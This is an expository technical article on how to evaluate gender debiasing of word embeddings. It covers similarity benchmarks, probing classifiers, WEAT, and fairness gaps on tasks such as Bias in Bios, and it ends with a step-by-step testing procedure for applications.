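Most of these differences are larger than the changes that debiasing papers report. Just putting a space before each word lowered the WordSim353 score of text-embedding-3-large from 0.723 to 0.551. The best scores are well above those of static embeddings, but Ranjan used the benchmark itself to choose the best of eight formats for each model. This is the tuning problem that Faruqui and colleagues described. The paper includes no test of whether the prompts help with any task.

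Benchmark scores also depend on how the vectors are compared. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derived word vectors from a large language model after showing it 48 examples. On MTurk-771, these vectors scored 0.668 when compared by cosine and 0.755 when compared by Spearman correlation. Static fastText vectors scored 0.753 with cosine, which the language model's vectors roughly matched only with Spearman correlation.

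A before-and-after comparison must therefore use the same sentences or prompt, the same layers and the same measure both times. Even then, averaging can hide damage. If debiasing applies a projection P to each final vector, then

average of Px₁, …, Pxₙ = P × (average of x₁, …, xₙ)

so the benchmark tests only what happens to the average. Suppose the vector for *bank* is m + d in sentences about finance and m − d in sentences about rivers, in equal numbers. The average is m. If no word's average vector has a component along d, projecting out d leaves every benchmark cosine unchanged, but the model's vectors no longer distinguish the two senses.

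Many applications also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation of Czech Sentence Embeddings* (2025) found that two models, XLM-R and FERNET, did poorly on sentence similarity but became the best at judging machine translations after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the vectors, so a similarity score measured beforehand describes vectors the finished system no longer uses.

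## Checking separately whether the bias is gone

A debiased embedding can keep almost all of its benchmark score even if a classifier can still tell which words used to lean male or female. After LEACE, GloVe's WordSim353 score fell only from 0.70 to 0.69, but a small neural network still recovered the words' gender with 96.3% accuracy. Researchers therefore need to measure the remaining gender information directly. They usually train a classifier, called a probe, on the debiased vectors of some words and test it on others.

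### Benchmark scores and probes on the same vectors

The LEACE result comes from an experiment by Saillenfest and Lemberger on about 22,000 GloVe words. They labeled each word male, female or neutral by its position along the original gender direction, so a classifier could separate the male and female words perfectly before debiasing. After debiasing, they trained neural networks to recover the labels, a task where guessing between male and female would be right half the time. They also scored each set of vectors on 196 WordSim353 pairs.

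They compared LEACE with three methods that try to hide gender from nonlinear classifiers too:

- FaRM, from *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (2022), trains a neural network to push words with the same gender label apart until the groups mix.
- KRaM works similarly but also tries to keep the overall volume of the vectors constant, so that they neither spread out nor collapse together. It comes from Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*.
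- LEOPARD looks for a projection that makes the whole distributions of male and female vectors match. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. A "cascaded" version applies a form of LEACE first, because LEOPARD alone can leave a difference between the groups' averages.

| Vectors | Dimensions | Probe accuracy | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 300 | 100.0% | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 298 | 96.3% | 0.69 |
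| FaRM | 295 | 52.7% | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 289 | 53.7% | 0.58 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 125 | 51.8% | 0.64 |

LEACE looks like the best method on WordSim353 alone, but this probe can still detect nearly all of the bias in its vectors. The probe detects almost none after the other three methods, though they lower the benchmark score by 0.06 to 0.13.

The differences among those three are less certain. The test set has about 4,400 male and female words, so each accuracy has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On 196 pairs, the gap between LEOPARD's 0.64 and FaRM's 0.57 would be significant under Steiger's test only if their cosines correlated at about 0.8 or higher. Scores also depend on training. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reported 0.48 for KRaM, while Saillenfest and Lemberger got 0.58 with their own implementation. That difference is larger than the gap between KRaM and LEOPARD.

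A low benchmark score does not show that the bias is gone either. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also trained an eraser with CLUB, a method for estimating how much information two variables share. The eraser destroyed most of what WordSim353 measures, leaving a score of only 0.06, yet a neural network could still recover gender with 98.1% accuracy.

### What LEACE guarantees

LEACE aims to stop linear classifiers, so the 96.3% does not mean it failed at that aim. A linear classifier adds up the numbers in a word's vector with fixed weights, so its boundary between male and female is flat. LEACE's guarantee against such classifiers comes from making the groups' average vectors equal.

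Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose that, along one direction, half of the male words are at −1 and half at 1, while an equal number of female words are all at 0. Both groups average 0, so a trained logistic regression gives every word the same probability of being male. But a rule that calls a word male whenever it is more than 0.5 from zero is always right. A neural network can learn this rule because it can combine several boundaries. (The guarantee concerns loss rather than accuracy. Even a single cutoff at 0.5, chosen by hand, would label 75% of these words correctly.)

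*LEACE* leaves nonlinear classifiers to other work and conjectures that an attribute cannot be hidden from all of them without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the attribute could be present in a form as hard to read as an encrypted message. The results for FaRM, KRaM and LEOPARD do not refute the conjecture, because a different probe might recover more of the attribute than the neural networks did.

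*Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that LEACE by construction leaves a fully trained logistic probe at chance on the data used to fit LEACE, so only held-out data can show whether the protection extends further. In the paper's experiments on chest X-rays, whether a patient had a chest tube was also still detectable after LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. This is a reason to run a separate probe on a group of words such as occupations, as well as on the whole vocabulary, when testing debiased word embeddings.

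### Stereotypes among neutral words

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) first argued that debiasing can leave most of the bias in place. They studied hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, whose developers had measured bias mainly by projection onto the gender direction. They argued that removing a word's component along this direction hides the bias without removing it, because most pairs of words stay about as similar as before. For example, *nurse* may no longer be closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*.

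This also explains why a steady benchmark score is weak evidence about bias. The score stays level when the cosines between words hardly change, and then words that share a stereotype also stay close to each other.

Gonen and Goldberg removed words that are gendered by definition, such as *mother*, and ran three kinds of test on the rest:

1. **Clustering.** They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original embedding, let an algorithm sort them into two clusters, and checked how well the clusters matched gender.
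2. **Neighbors.** For each word, they measured the share of its nearest neighbors that had originally leaned male or female. They then correlated this with the word's own original position along the gender direction.
3. **Classification.** They trained a nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others.

| Test | Original → hard debiasing | GloVe → GN-GloVe |
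|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Correlation with neighbors, all words | 0.741 → 0.686 | 0.773 → 0.736 |
| Correlation with neighbors, professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

Both methods reduced every number, but not by much. The clustering and classification tests used the most strongly gendered words, where remaining bias is easiest to find, so the results probably overstate how easily gender can be recovered for a typical word. They are still relevant to applications. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a résumé-screening system, which could learn to favor men based on some stereotyped words and extend the preference to others without seeing *he* or *she*.

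### INLP and the choice of probe

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated these tests on INLP, the method that had raised GloVe's similarity scores so much. The results depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, accuracy | 100% | 49.3% |
| Neural network, accuracy | – | 85.0% |
| Overlap between clusters and gender (V-measure) | 100% | 0.31% |
| Correlation with neighbors, professions | 0.852 | 0.734 |

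After INLP, the linear classifier predicted gender no better than chance, as the method intends. The clusters no longer matched gender either, a clear improvement on hard debiasing. Yet a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered most of the gender labels. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried the type of nonlinear SVM that Gonen and Goldberg had used, and it did no better than chance. Anyone who had run only the SVM would have concluded that the gender information was gone.

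A probe that scores at chance therefore shows only that this probe, trained this way, detected nothing. It is safer to train several kinds of probe and report the most accurate one. Mean projection gives results similar to INLP's. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that after mean projection, a neural network recovered gender with 81.6% accuracy, and the neighbor correlation was 0.745.

The neighbor test is harder to interpret than the others because its gender labels come from the original embedding. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that *chemist* can still count as male-leaning after debiasing because it is close to other scientific professions that used to lean male. But *chemist* should be close to those professions, and moving it away would make the embedding worse, so a correlation of zero is not a sensible target. The test is more useful for showing that stereotyped words still cluster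 together than for measuring how much of that closeness is bias.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017, measures whether two groups of words differ in their associations. One version uses eight male names, such as *John* and *Paul*, and eight female names, such as *Amy* and *Joan*. For each name w, it calculates

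s(w) = average cosine with career words − average cosine with family words

The career words include *salary* and *office*, and the family words include *home* and *children*. If s is higher for the male names, the embedding associates men more with careers. To see whether chance could explain the difference, researchers shuffle the names between the two groups and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.

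Gonen and Goldberg ran three versions of the test, including one that compares mathematics with the arts and one that compares science with the arts. They found significant associations after both hard debiasing and GN-GloVe, with p-values from 0 to 0.047. After INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues found no significant association in any of the three versions (p = 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761).

These p-values are a poor measure of how much bias remains. There are only 12,870 ways to split 16 names into two groups of eight, and GN-GloVe's p-value for careers and families, 7.7 × 10⁻⁵, is about 1 in 12,870. Apparently no other split gave a stronger association, so a more biased embedding could hardly have had a lower p-value.

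WEAT also depends on the choice of words. With eight words in a list, replacing one changes each average by an eighth of the difference between the two words' cosines. Some choices are debatable, such as *Einstein* in the science list and *Shakespeare* in the arts list, which are both names of men. Haghighatkhah and colleagues cite work by Ethayarajh and colleagues in which different attribute words gave significant results in opposite directions, although in a simplified test with one attribute word at a time.

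WEAT scores also depend on the number of projections. Haghighatkhah and colleagues followed the scores through 35 rounds of INLP. The scores fell in the first two to four rounds, rose again, and dropped sharply between rounds 20 and 25. For science and the arts, the final score was −0.310, so the association had reversed. A test only for the stereotyped direction would miss this. Random projections after mean projection lowered the scores by similar amounts, so Haghighatkhah and colleagues saw no evidence that the later rounds of INLP removed more gender bias.

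### Plotting usefulness against remaining information

Most debiasing methods have a setting that controls how much gender information they remove, such as the number of INLP rounds or the weight of a gender penalty. A plot across several settings shows how far benchmark scores fall with each reduction in that information.

1. Choose a range of settings, from very light to very heavy debiasing.
2. At each setting, debias the vectors, train new probes and record the highest accuracy on held-out words.
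3. Compute the benchmark score at each setting, always on the same word pairs.
4. Plot probe accuracy on the horizontal axis and the benchmark score on the vertical axis, and join the points for each method. The best results are at the top left, where the score is high and gender is hard to recover.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's results for the two versions of LEOPARD provide the points for such a plot. Each cell lists the probe's accuracy, then the WordSim353 score.

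| Dimensions kept | Standard LEOPARD | Cascaded LEOPARD |
|---|---|---|
| 275 | 88.8%, 0.72 | 87.3%, 0.73 |
| 250 | 85.5%, 0.69 | 80.6%, 0.68 |
| 200 | 77.5%, 0.65 | 65.2%, 0.64 |
| 175 | 74.0%, 0.62 | 58.9%, 0.63 |
| 125 | 65.6%, 0.54 | 51.8%, 0.64 |
| 75 | 57.3%, 0.45 | 50.7%, 0.60 |
| 25 | 51.1%, 0.24 | 50.1%, 0.49 |

With 275 dimensions, both versions score higher than the original GloVe vectors, but the probe still recovers gender almost nine times out of ten. With cascaded LEOPARD, reducing the dimensions from 200 to 125 lowers the probe's accuracy almost to chance without lowering the benchmark score. Reducing them from 75 to 25 lowers the score by 0.11 and barely changes the probe's accuracy.

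Comparing the methods at a single point on each curve could produce almost any ranking. Standard LEOPARD with 200 dimensions scores slightly higher than the cascaded version with 125 (0.65 against 0.64), but it leaves far more gender information. A fairer comparison holds one of the two measures fixed and compares the other. If a researcher wants the probe's accuracy below 60%, the cascaded version can keep 175 dimensions and score 0.63. Among the settings in the table, the standard version meets that limit only with 75 dimensions or fewer, where it scores at most 0.45.

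The experiment tested FaRM and KRaM at only one setting each, so it doesn't show how they would do at others. Cascaded LEOPARD with 125 dimensions does better than either on both measures, but the researchers could choose that point from 11 settings. Other training choices also move a method along its curve. Training the same 125-dimension version on batches of 512 words instead of the full training set raised the score from 0.64 to 0.67 and the probe's accuracy from 51.8% to 62.5%.

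The choice of measure can change the ranking too. Saillenfest and Lemberger also calculated neighbor overlap, counting half of all words as neighbors, so that unrelated vectors would score 0.50. Standard LEOPARD with 75 dimensions did better than FaRM on this measure (0.75 against 0.67) but worse on WordSim353 (0.45 against 0.57).

Accuracy on held-out words is easier to interpret as the horizontal axis than description length, which some papers use. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels with the help of a probe, and a higher number is supposed to mean that gender is harder to recover. But for cascaded LEOPARD, it rose to 34.1 kilobits with 75 dimensions and then fell to 25.9 with 25, even though the probe's accuracy also fell slightly. Transmitting the training labels without any vectors would take only about 17 kilobits, so the higher values probably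 reflect confident mistakes by the probe rather than gender being better hidden.

Whichever measures they plot, researchers should choose the final setting on different words and pairs from the ones they report.

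## Testing fairness in the application

A benchmark score can't show whether an application is fair, because the benchmark contains only word pairs. It includes no decisions about people and no error rates for different groups. If a recruitment site sorts biographies by profession, a fairness test has to check whether the site correctly classifies male nurses as often as female nurses. That requires a working system and test biographies labeled with each person's profession and gender.

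### Measuring gaps between groups

The TPR gap compares how often a system correctly identifies true cases in two groups. For nurses, it is

P(labeled nurse | a woman who is a nurse) − P(labeled nurse | a man who is a nurse)

Demographic parity ignores whether the labels are correct. It holds if the system gives a label to the same share of each group.

Suppose a test set has 100 women, 40 of them nurses, and 100 men, 10 of them nurses. The table compares four invented systems.

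| System | Women nurses found | Men nurses found | Others labeled nurse by mistake | TPR gap | Difference in share labeled nurse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 36 of 40 | 6 of 10 | 4 women, 2 men | 0.30 | 0.32 | 93% |
| Cautious | 24 of 40 | 6 of 10 | None | 0 | 0.18 | 90% |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 | None | 0 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Labels nobody a nurse | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 | None | 0 | 0 | 75% |

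The cautious system closes the TPR gap by missing 12 more women, without finding any more men. The perfect system violates demographic parity because more of the women than of the men are nurses. The useless system satisfies both measures, much as an embedding of zeros removes all gender bias. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the accuracy and the rates for each group.

To combine the gaps for many professions into one number, researchers usually square them, average the squares and take the square root. Opposite gaps don't cancel out in this root mean square (RMS). For example, gaps of 0.30 and −0.30 have an average of 0 but an RMS of 0.30. The RMS also gives rare professions as much weight as common ones.

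Definitions of the demographic parity difference vary. Saillenfest and Lemberger add up the differences over all labels, while Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, average them. For the typical system above, with the labels "nurse" and "not nurse", the first method gives 0.64 and the second 0.32.

### Predicting professions from biographies

The standard test of this kind is Bias in Bios, which De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019. It contains almost 400,000 short biographies from the web, each labeled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. A classifier predicts the profession from the text.

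Many of the professions are very unbalanced by gender. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) lists 3,696 dietitians of one gender and 289 of the other. (The table's column headings seem to be swapped, since they label most of the dietitians and models as men.) A classifier can therefore gain accuracy by using gender as a clue. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the TPR gap for a profession correlates strongly with the share of women in it.

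Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on three kinds of biography vector: word counts, the sum of the words' FastText vectors, and a vector from BERT. They removed gender from the vectors, then used a logistic classifier to predict the profession.

| Biography vector | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Correlation between gap and share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
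| FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

With FastText, INLP halved the gap but lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, which is about 5,000 more mistakes on the 98,344 test biographies. The lower correlation is also an improvement, because the remaining gaps follow the gender balance of each profession less closely. Deleting names and pronouns from the text is simpler but less effective; De-Arteaga and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.71 using word vectors.

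INLP's gains on the similarity benchmarks and these fairness results come from different vectors and different projections, so together they don't show that INLP makes vectors both fairer and better. The SimLex-999 score rose for GloVe vectors after 35 rounds of INLP trained on lists of male- and female-leaning words, while the TPR gap fell for FastText vectors after 150 rounds trained on the genders of people in biographies. These experiments don't show how the second projection affects similarity scores.

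Projecting a sum of word vectors gives the same result as projecting each vector and then adding them, so a researcher could easily apply the biography projection to the FastText word vectors and score them on SimLex-999. That would measure usefulness and fairness for the same vectors.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the biography experiment and compared INLP with mean projection, using one projection for each of the 28 professions. With FastText, mean projection had slightly higher accuracy (75.6% against 73.6%) and a slightly smaller gap (0.092 against 0.103). With BERT, INLP had the smaller gap (0.065 against 0.083). Ravfogel and colleagues had reported a gap of 0.095 for INLP on BERT, so the two INLP results differed by more (0.030) than INLP and mean projection did in the repeated experiment (0.018).

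Some of this variation may come from small groups. In three professions, one gender has fewer than 300 biographies, which leaves about 50 to 70 in a test set with a quarter of the data. If a classifier's true TPR were 0.6 for both genders in these professions, sampling error in the smaller groups would produce an RMS gap of about 0.02 over all 28 professions, even if the other 25 had no gap. The gap of 0.001 that Haghighatkhah and colleagues report for mean projection on word counts is therefore suspiciously low.

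Researchers should also measure the gap on people the system has not seen. *What's in a Name?* (2019) tests a method that needs no gender labels. The method reduced the gap only from 0.173 to 0.165. At its stronger setting, the gap was 0.05 on the training biographies, but on the test biographies it was larger than at the weaker setting. The paper suggests this was due to overfitting.

### Stronger erasure and newer models

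Saillenfest and Lemberger tested whether methods that hide gender from nonlinear classifiers also make profession prediction fairer. They used BERT vectors, with a neural network as the profession classifier.

| Vectors | Accuracy | RMS TPR gap | Demographic parity difference | Correlation between gap and share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 350 dimensions | 72.7% | 0.104 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
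| Cascaded LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| FaRM | 55.6% | 0.073 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| KRaM | 51.4% | 0.065 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

KRaM has the smallest gap, but it gets almost half of the professions wrong. Guessing "professor" for everyone would be right about 30% of the time and have no gap, so part of KRaM's apparent fairness may reflect a worse classifier. LEOPARD with 250 dimensions keeps much more accuracy and removes about a third of the gap. Going from 350 dimensions to 250 lowers accuracy by 2.6 points without reducing the gap, though it weakens the link with the share of women.

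Saillenfest and Lemberger also report demographic parity because they consider the TPR gap a poor measure when profession and gender are closely related. In that case, strong debiasing inevitably makes the predictions less accurate. Demographic parity has a similar problem, since even a perfect classifier violates it when the groups have different professions.

The best method also depends on the application, so someone who chose a method from the biography results could easily pick the wrong one for tweets. In a second test, the system judged whether tweets were happy or sad, and the researchers erased information about whether the tweet was in African American or Standard American English. KRaM lowered accuracy only from 75.8% to 73.9% and cut the gap from 0.150 to 0.066. Cascaded LEOPARD with 75 dimensions had about the same accuracy, 73.5%, but a larger gap of 0.101.

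In October 2026, Simai and colleagues published a method that loses less information about professions. An encoder turns each vector into a code, and a decoder must rebuild the original vector from the code and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and a penalty discourages statistical dependence between the code and gender. The table gives approximate results on Bias in Bios, where always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time.

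| Model | Accuracy of a gender probe | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 57% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 63% | 81% |

On BERT, an earlier method called Obliviator kept only 56% profession accuracy at a similar level of erasure, or 61% when trained with the profession labels. So it is now possible to prevent a strong probe from predicting gender without making the vectors useless for predicting profession.

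These results, however, concern leakage and accuracy, not fairness. Simai and colleagues measured group fairness after erasure only on tweets, where their method reached about 70% accuracy with a TPR gap of around 0.04. They state that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", because the attribute can be entangled with information the task needs.

### Bias in the vectors and bias in the application

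Testing a whole application takes more work than testing vectors, so researchers have often measured bias in the vectors and assumed that reducing it would make applications fairer. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) tested that assumption for WEAT, which compares how closely two groups of words are associated with, for example, careers and families.

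They trained word2vec and fastText embeddings and used two methods to make many versions with more or less bias. The first removed stereotyped sentences, such as those linking *she* and *housekeeper*, from the training text. The second, Attract-Repel, adjusted the vectors after training, for instance by moving *she* closer to *analyst* and away from *housekeeper*. Running either method in reverse increased the bias. For each version, they measured the bias of the vectors with WEAT, trained an application on the vectors while keeping them fixed, and measured the application's bias.

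They tested coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. The coreference sentences came from WinoBias, which checks whether a system does worse when *she* refers to a farmer than when *he* does. The hate speech task was to label abusive tweets. For both tasks, they compared groups by recall (the TPR) and by precision, the share of the system's positive labels that are correct. Both measures matter for hate speech because a missed case leaves abuse online and a false alarm censors a harmless tweet.

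| Task and type of bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | No overall correlation | No overall correlation |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | No positive correlation | Negative for precision |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative for precision | Positive for recall, but only after changing the training text |

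No correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the application held across tasks, languages and embeddings. In English hate speech detection, there was no overall correlation for recall, but the correlation was positive when the finished vectors had been adjusted and negative when the training text had been changed. The Spanish results are less certain because there were fewer versions of the embeddings to compare.

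Even the direction of the bias could depend on the embedding. Before any changes, the English hate speech detector's precision with fastText was 10 points higher on abuse aimed at men than on abuse aimed at women. With word2vec, it was 4 points lower.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test applications directly, even if they work on embeddings. They did not test hard debiasing or similar projections, but expected these methods to change WEAT scores without changing bias in applications, because words keep most of their neighbors after debiasing. The biography results show that a projection can reduce an application's TPR gap, at least when it removes gender from representations of whole texts using labels from the same task.

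Their experiments tested a measure of bias, WEAT, not a similarity benchmark. The result means that a lower WEAT score is not evidence of a fairer application unless someone has shown the link for that task. Scores on SimLex-999, WordSim353 and MTurk-771 aren't evidence of fairness either, regardless of this study, because those benchmarks measure neither bias nor an application's errors. A benchmark score could still correlate with a TPR gap across several versions of an embedding, for example because heavier debiasing lowered both. But that correlation would only reflect the strength of the debiasing, and there would be no reason to expect it with another method.

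### Replies and refinements

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues may have found weak correlations partly because their two measures covered different stereotypes. One of their WEAT versions concerns mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias concerns occupations. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) corrected this by taking the words for WEAT from the application's own test data. They made 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and calculated Spearman correlations.

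| Application | WEAT with the standard words | WEAT with matching words |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the words made WEAT a good predictor for coreference but not for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because coreference test sentences link particular words, such as *she* and *physician*, much as WEAT does. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on more than whether it contains a hateful word.

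Katô and Miyao also used the matching words, with their close neighbors, to change the amount of bias in the embeddings. The high correlations therefore show that changing the associations of occupation words affects a test built on those words, but they do not show that WEAT would predict the effect of a general projection. When WEAT was 0, the coreference system's F1 score was still about 0.1 higher on stereotyped sentences than on the others, so treating 0 as unbiased would have missed this gap.

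Tests of applications can also mislead. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *Choose Your Lenses*, support measuring bias in applications because it is more closely connected to specific harms. But they found that most studies report only a few of the available measures, and that results vary significantly with the choice of measure and the makeup of the test data. They also criticize using each dataset only with its own measure, which makes it hard to tell whether the dataset or the measure produced a result.

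More recent work on language models is still divided. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reports that some studies of fine-tuned models found little connection between bias in the model and bias in the task, while others found stronger links when prompting the model. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) argues that earlier studies could not settle the question because they measured the two kinds of bias differently. Using the same measures for both, it finds that bias in a pretrained model can carry over to later tasks.

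This agrees with Katô and Miyao's result that the match between measures matters. However, *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten tests of model output on ten leading models and found that even these ranked the models differently. A general bias test is therefore a poor substitute for one that uses the application's own task and data.

### How a classifier relearns bias

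A classifier that takes debiased vectors as input still learns from its own training data. If gender helps predict the labels in that data, the classifier will tend to use any gender information left in the vectors.

Suppose a biography fits a nurse and a surgeon equally well, but the classifier can still infer gender correctly 85% of the time. In its training data, 90% of nurses and 30% of surgeons are women. It will then infer that 78% of nurses are women (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15) and that 36% of surgeons are. If the two professions are equally common, someone it infers to be a woman has a 68% chance of being a nurse (0.78/1.14), compared with 26% for someone it infers to be a man. The classifier will therefore label most men with such biographies as surgeons, including those who are nurses. If women made up the same share of both professions, inferred gender would not help the classifier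 tell them apart.

Ravfogel and colleagues showed this effect in the tweet task. They kept the numbers of happy and sad tweets equal, as well as the numbers of tweets in each dialect, and changed only the share of happy tweets that were in African American English.

| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy, before and after INLP | TPR gap, before and after INLP |
|---|---|---|
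| 50% | 76%, 75% | 0.19, 0.16 |
| 60% | 78%, 74% | 0.29, 0.22 |
| 70% | 81%, 66% | 0.38, 0.24 |
| 80% | 84%, 67% | 0.45, 0.15 |

The vectors always came from the same pretrained model, so the classifier's data caused the gap to more than double. INLP reduced the gap in every case, but it also lowered accuracy by 15 to 17 points in the two most unbalanced cases. The gap remained even with balanced data, possibly because the system was worse at processing one dialect.

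A classifier can recover gender from debiased vectors in several ways:

- It may be nonlinear, while the debiasing method protects only against linear classifiers.
- Gender may be hidden in the dataset as a whole but not within one profession. Ravfogel and colleagues addressed this by training each round of INLP on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.
- The text may contain words that the method left alone. Hard debiasing doesn't change *she* or *father*, so a classifier can still read gender from them.
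- The application may update the word vectors during training, which can put the removed information back.

Even refitting a linear classifier can undo part of the gain in fairness, as it did in the *LEACE* experiment on biographies. The fairness test therefore has to use the final, fully trained classifier.

### The order of tests for an application

The cheap tests are useful for rejecting bad candidates early, but the decision should depend on the finished system.

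1. **Choose the measure of harm.** Decide which mistakes hurt people and which groups to compare. If the main danger is overlooking qualified applicants, compare TPRs. If it is false accusations, compare false positive rates. Set the largest acceptable gap and loss of accuracy before seeing any results.
2. **Check for damage.** Score the vectors on the similarity benchmarks before and after debiasing, using the same projection that the application will use. Investigate a large drop, but don't treat a steady or higher score as evidence of fairness.
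3. **Look for remaining information.** Train several probes on the application's own texts, including separate probes within each profession or other class. If gender is still easy to recover, expect the classifier to find it too.
4. **Train the complete system.** Use the real training data and the intended classifier, with and without debiasing, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Include simpler remedies, such as deleting names and pronouns or balancing the training data.
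5. **Measure the gaps on new people.** Report accuracy, each group's rates for every class, the RMS TPR gap and the demographic parity difference. Resample people to get confidence intervals, and note which groups are too small for a reliable result. Haghighatkhah and colleagues stress that the test data should represent the real use, especially for something like screening résumés.
6. **Repeat step 5 after every change.** New training data, a refitted classifier or a different group of users can bring a gap back even if the word vectors stay the same.
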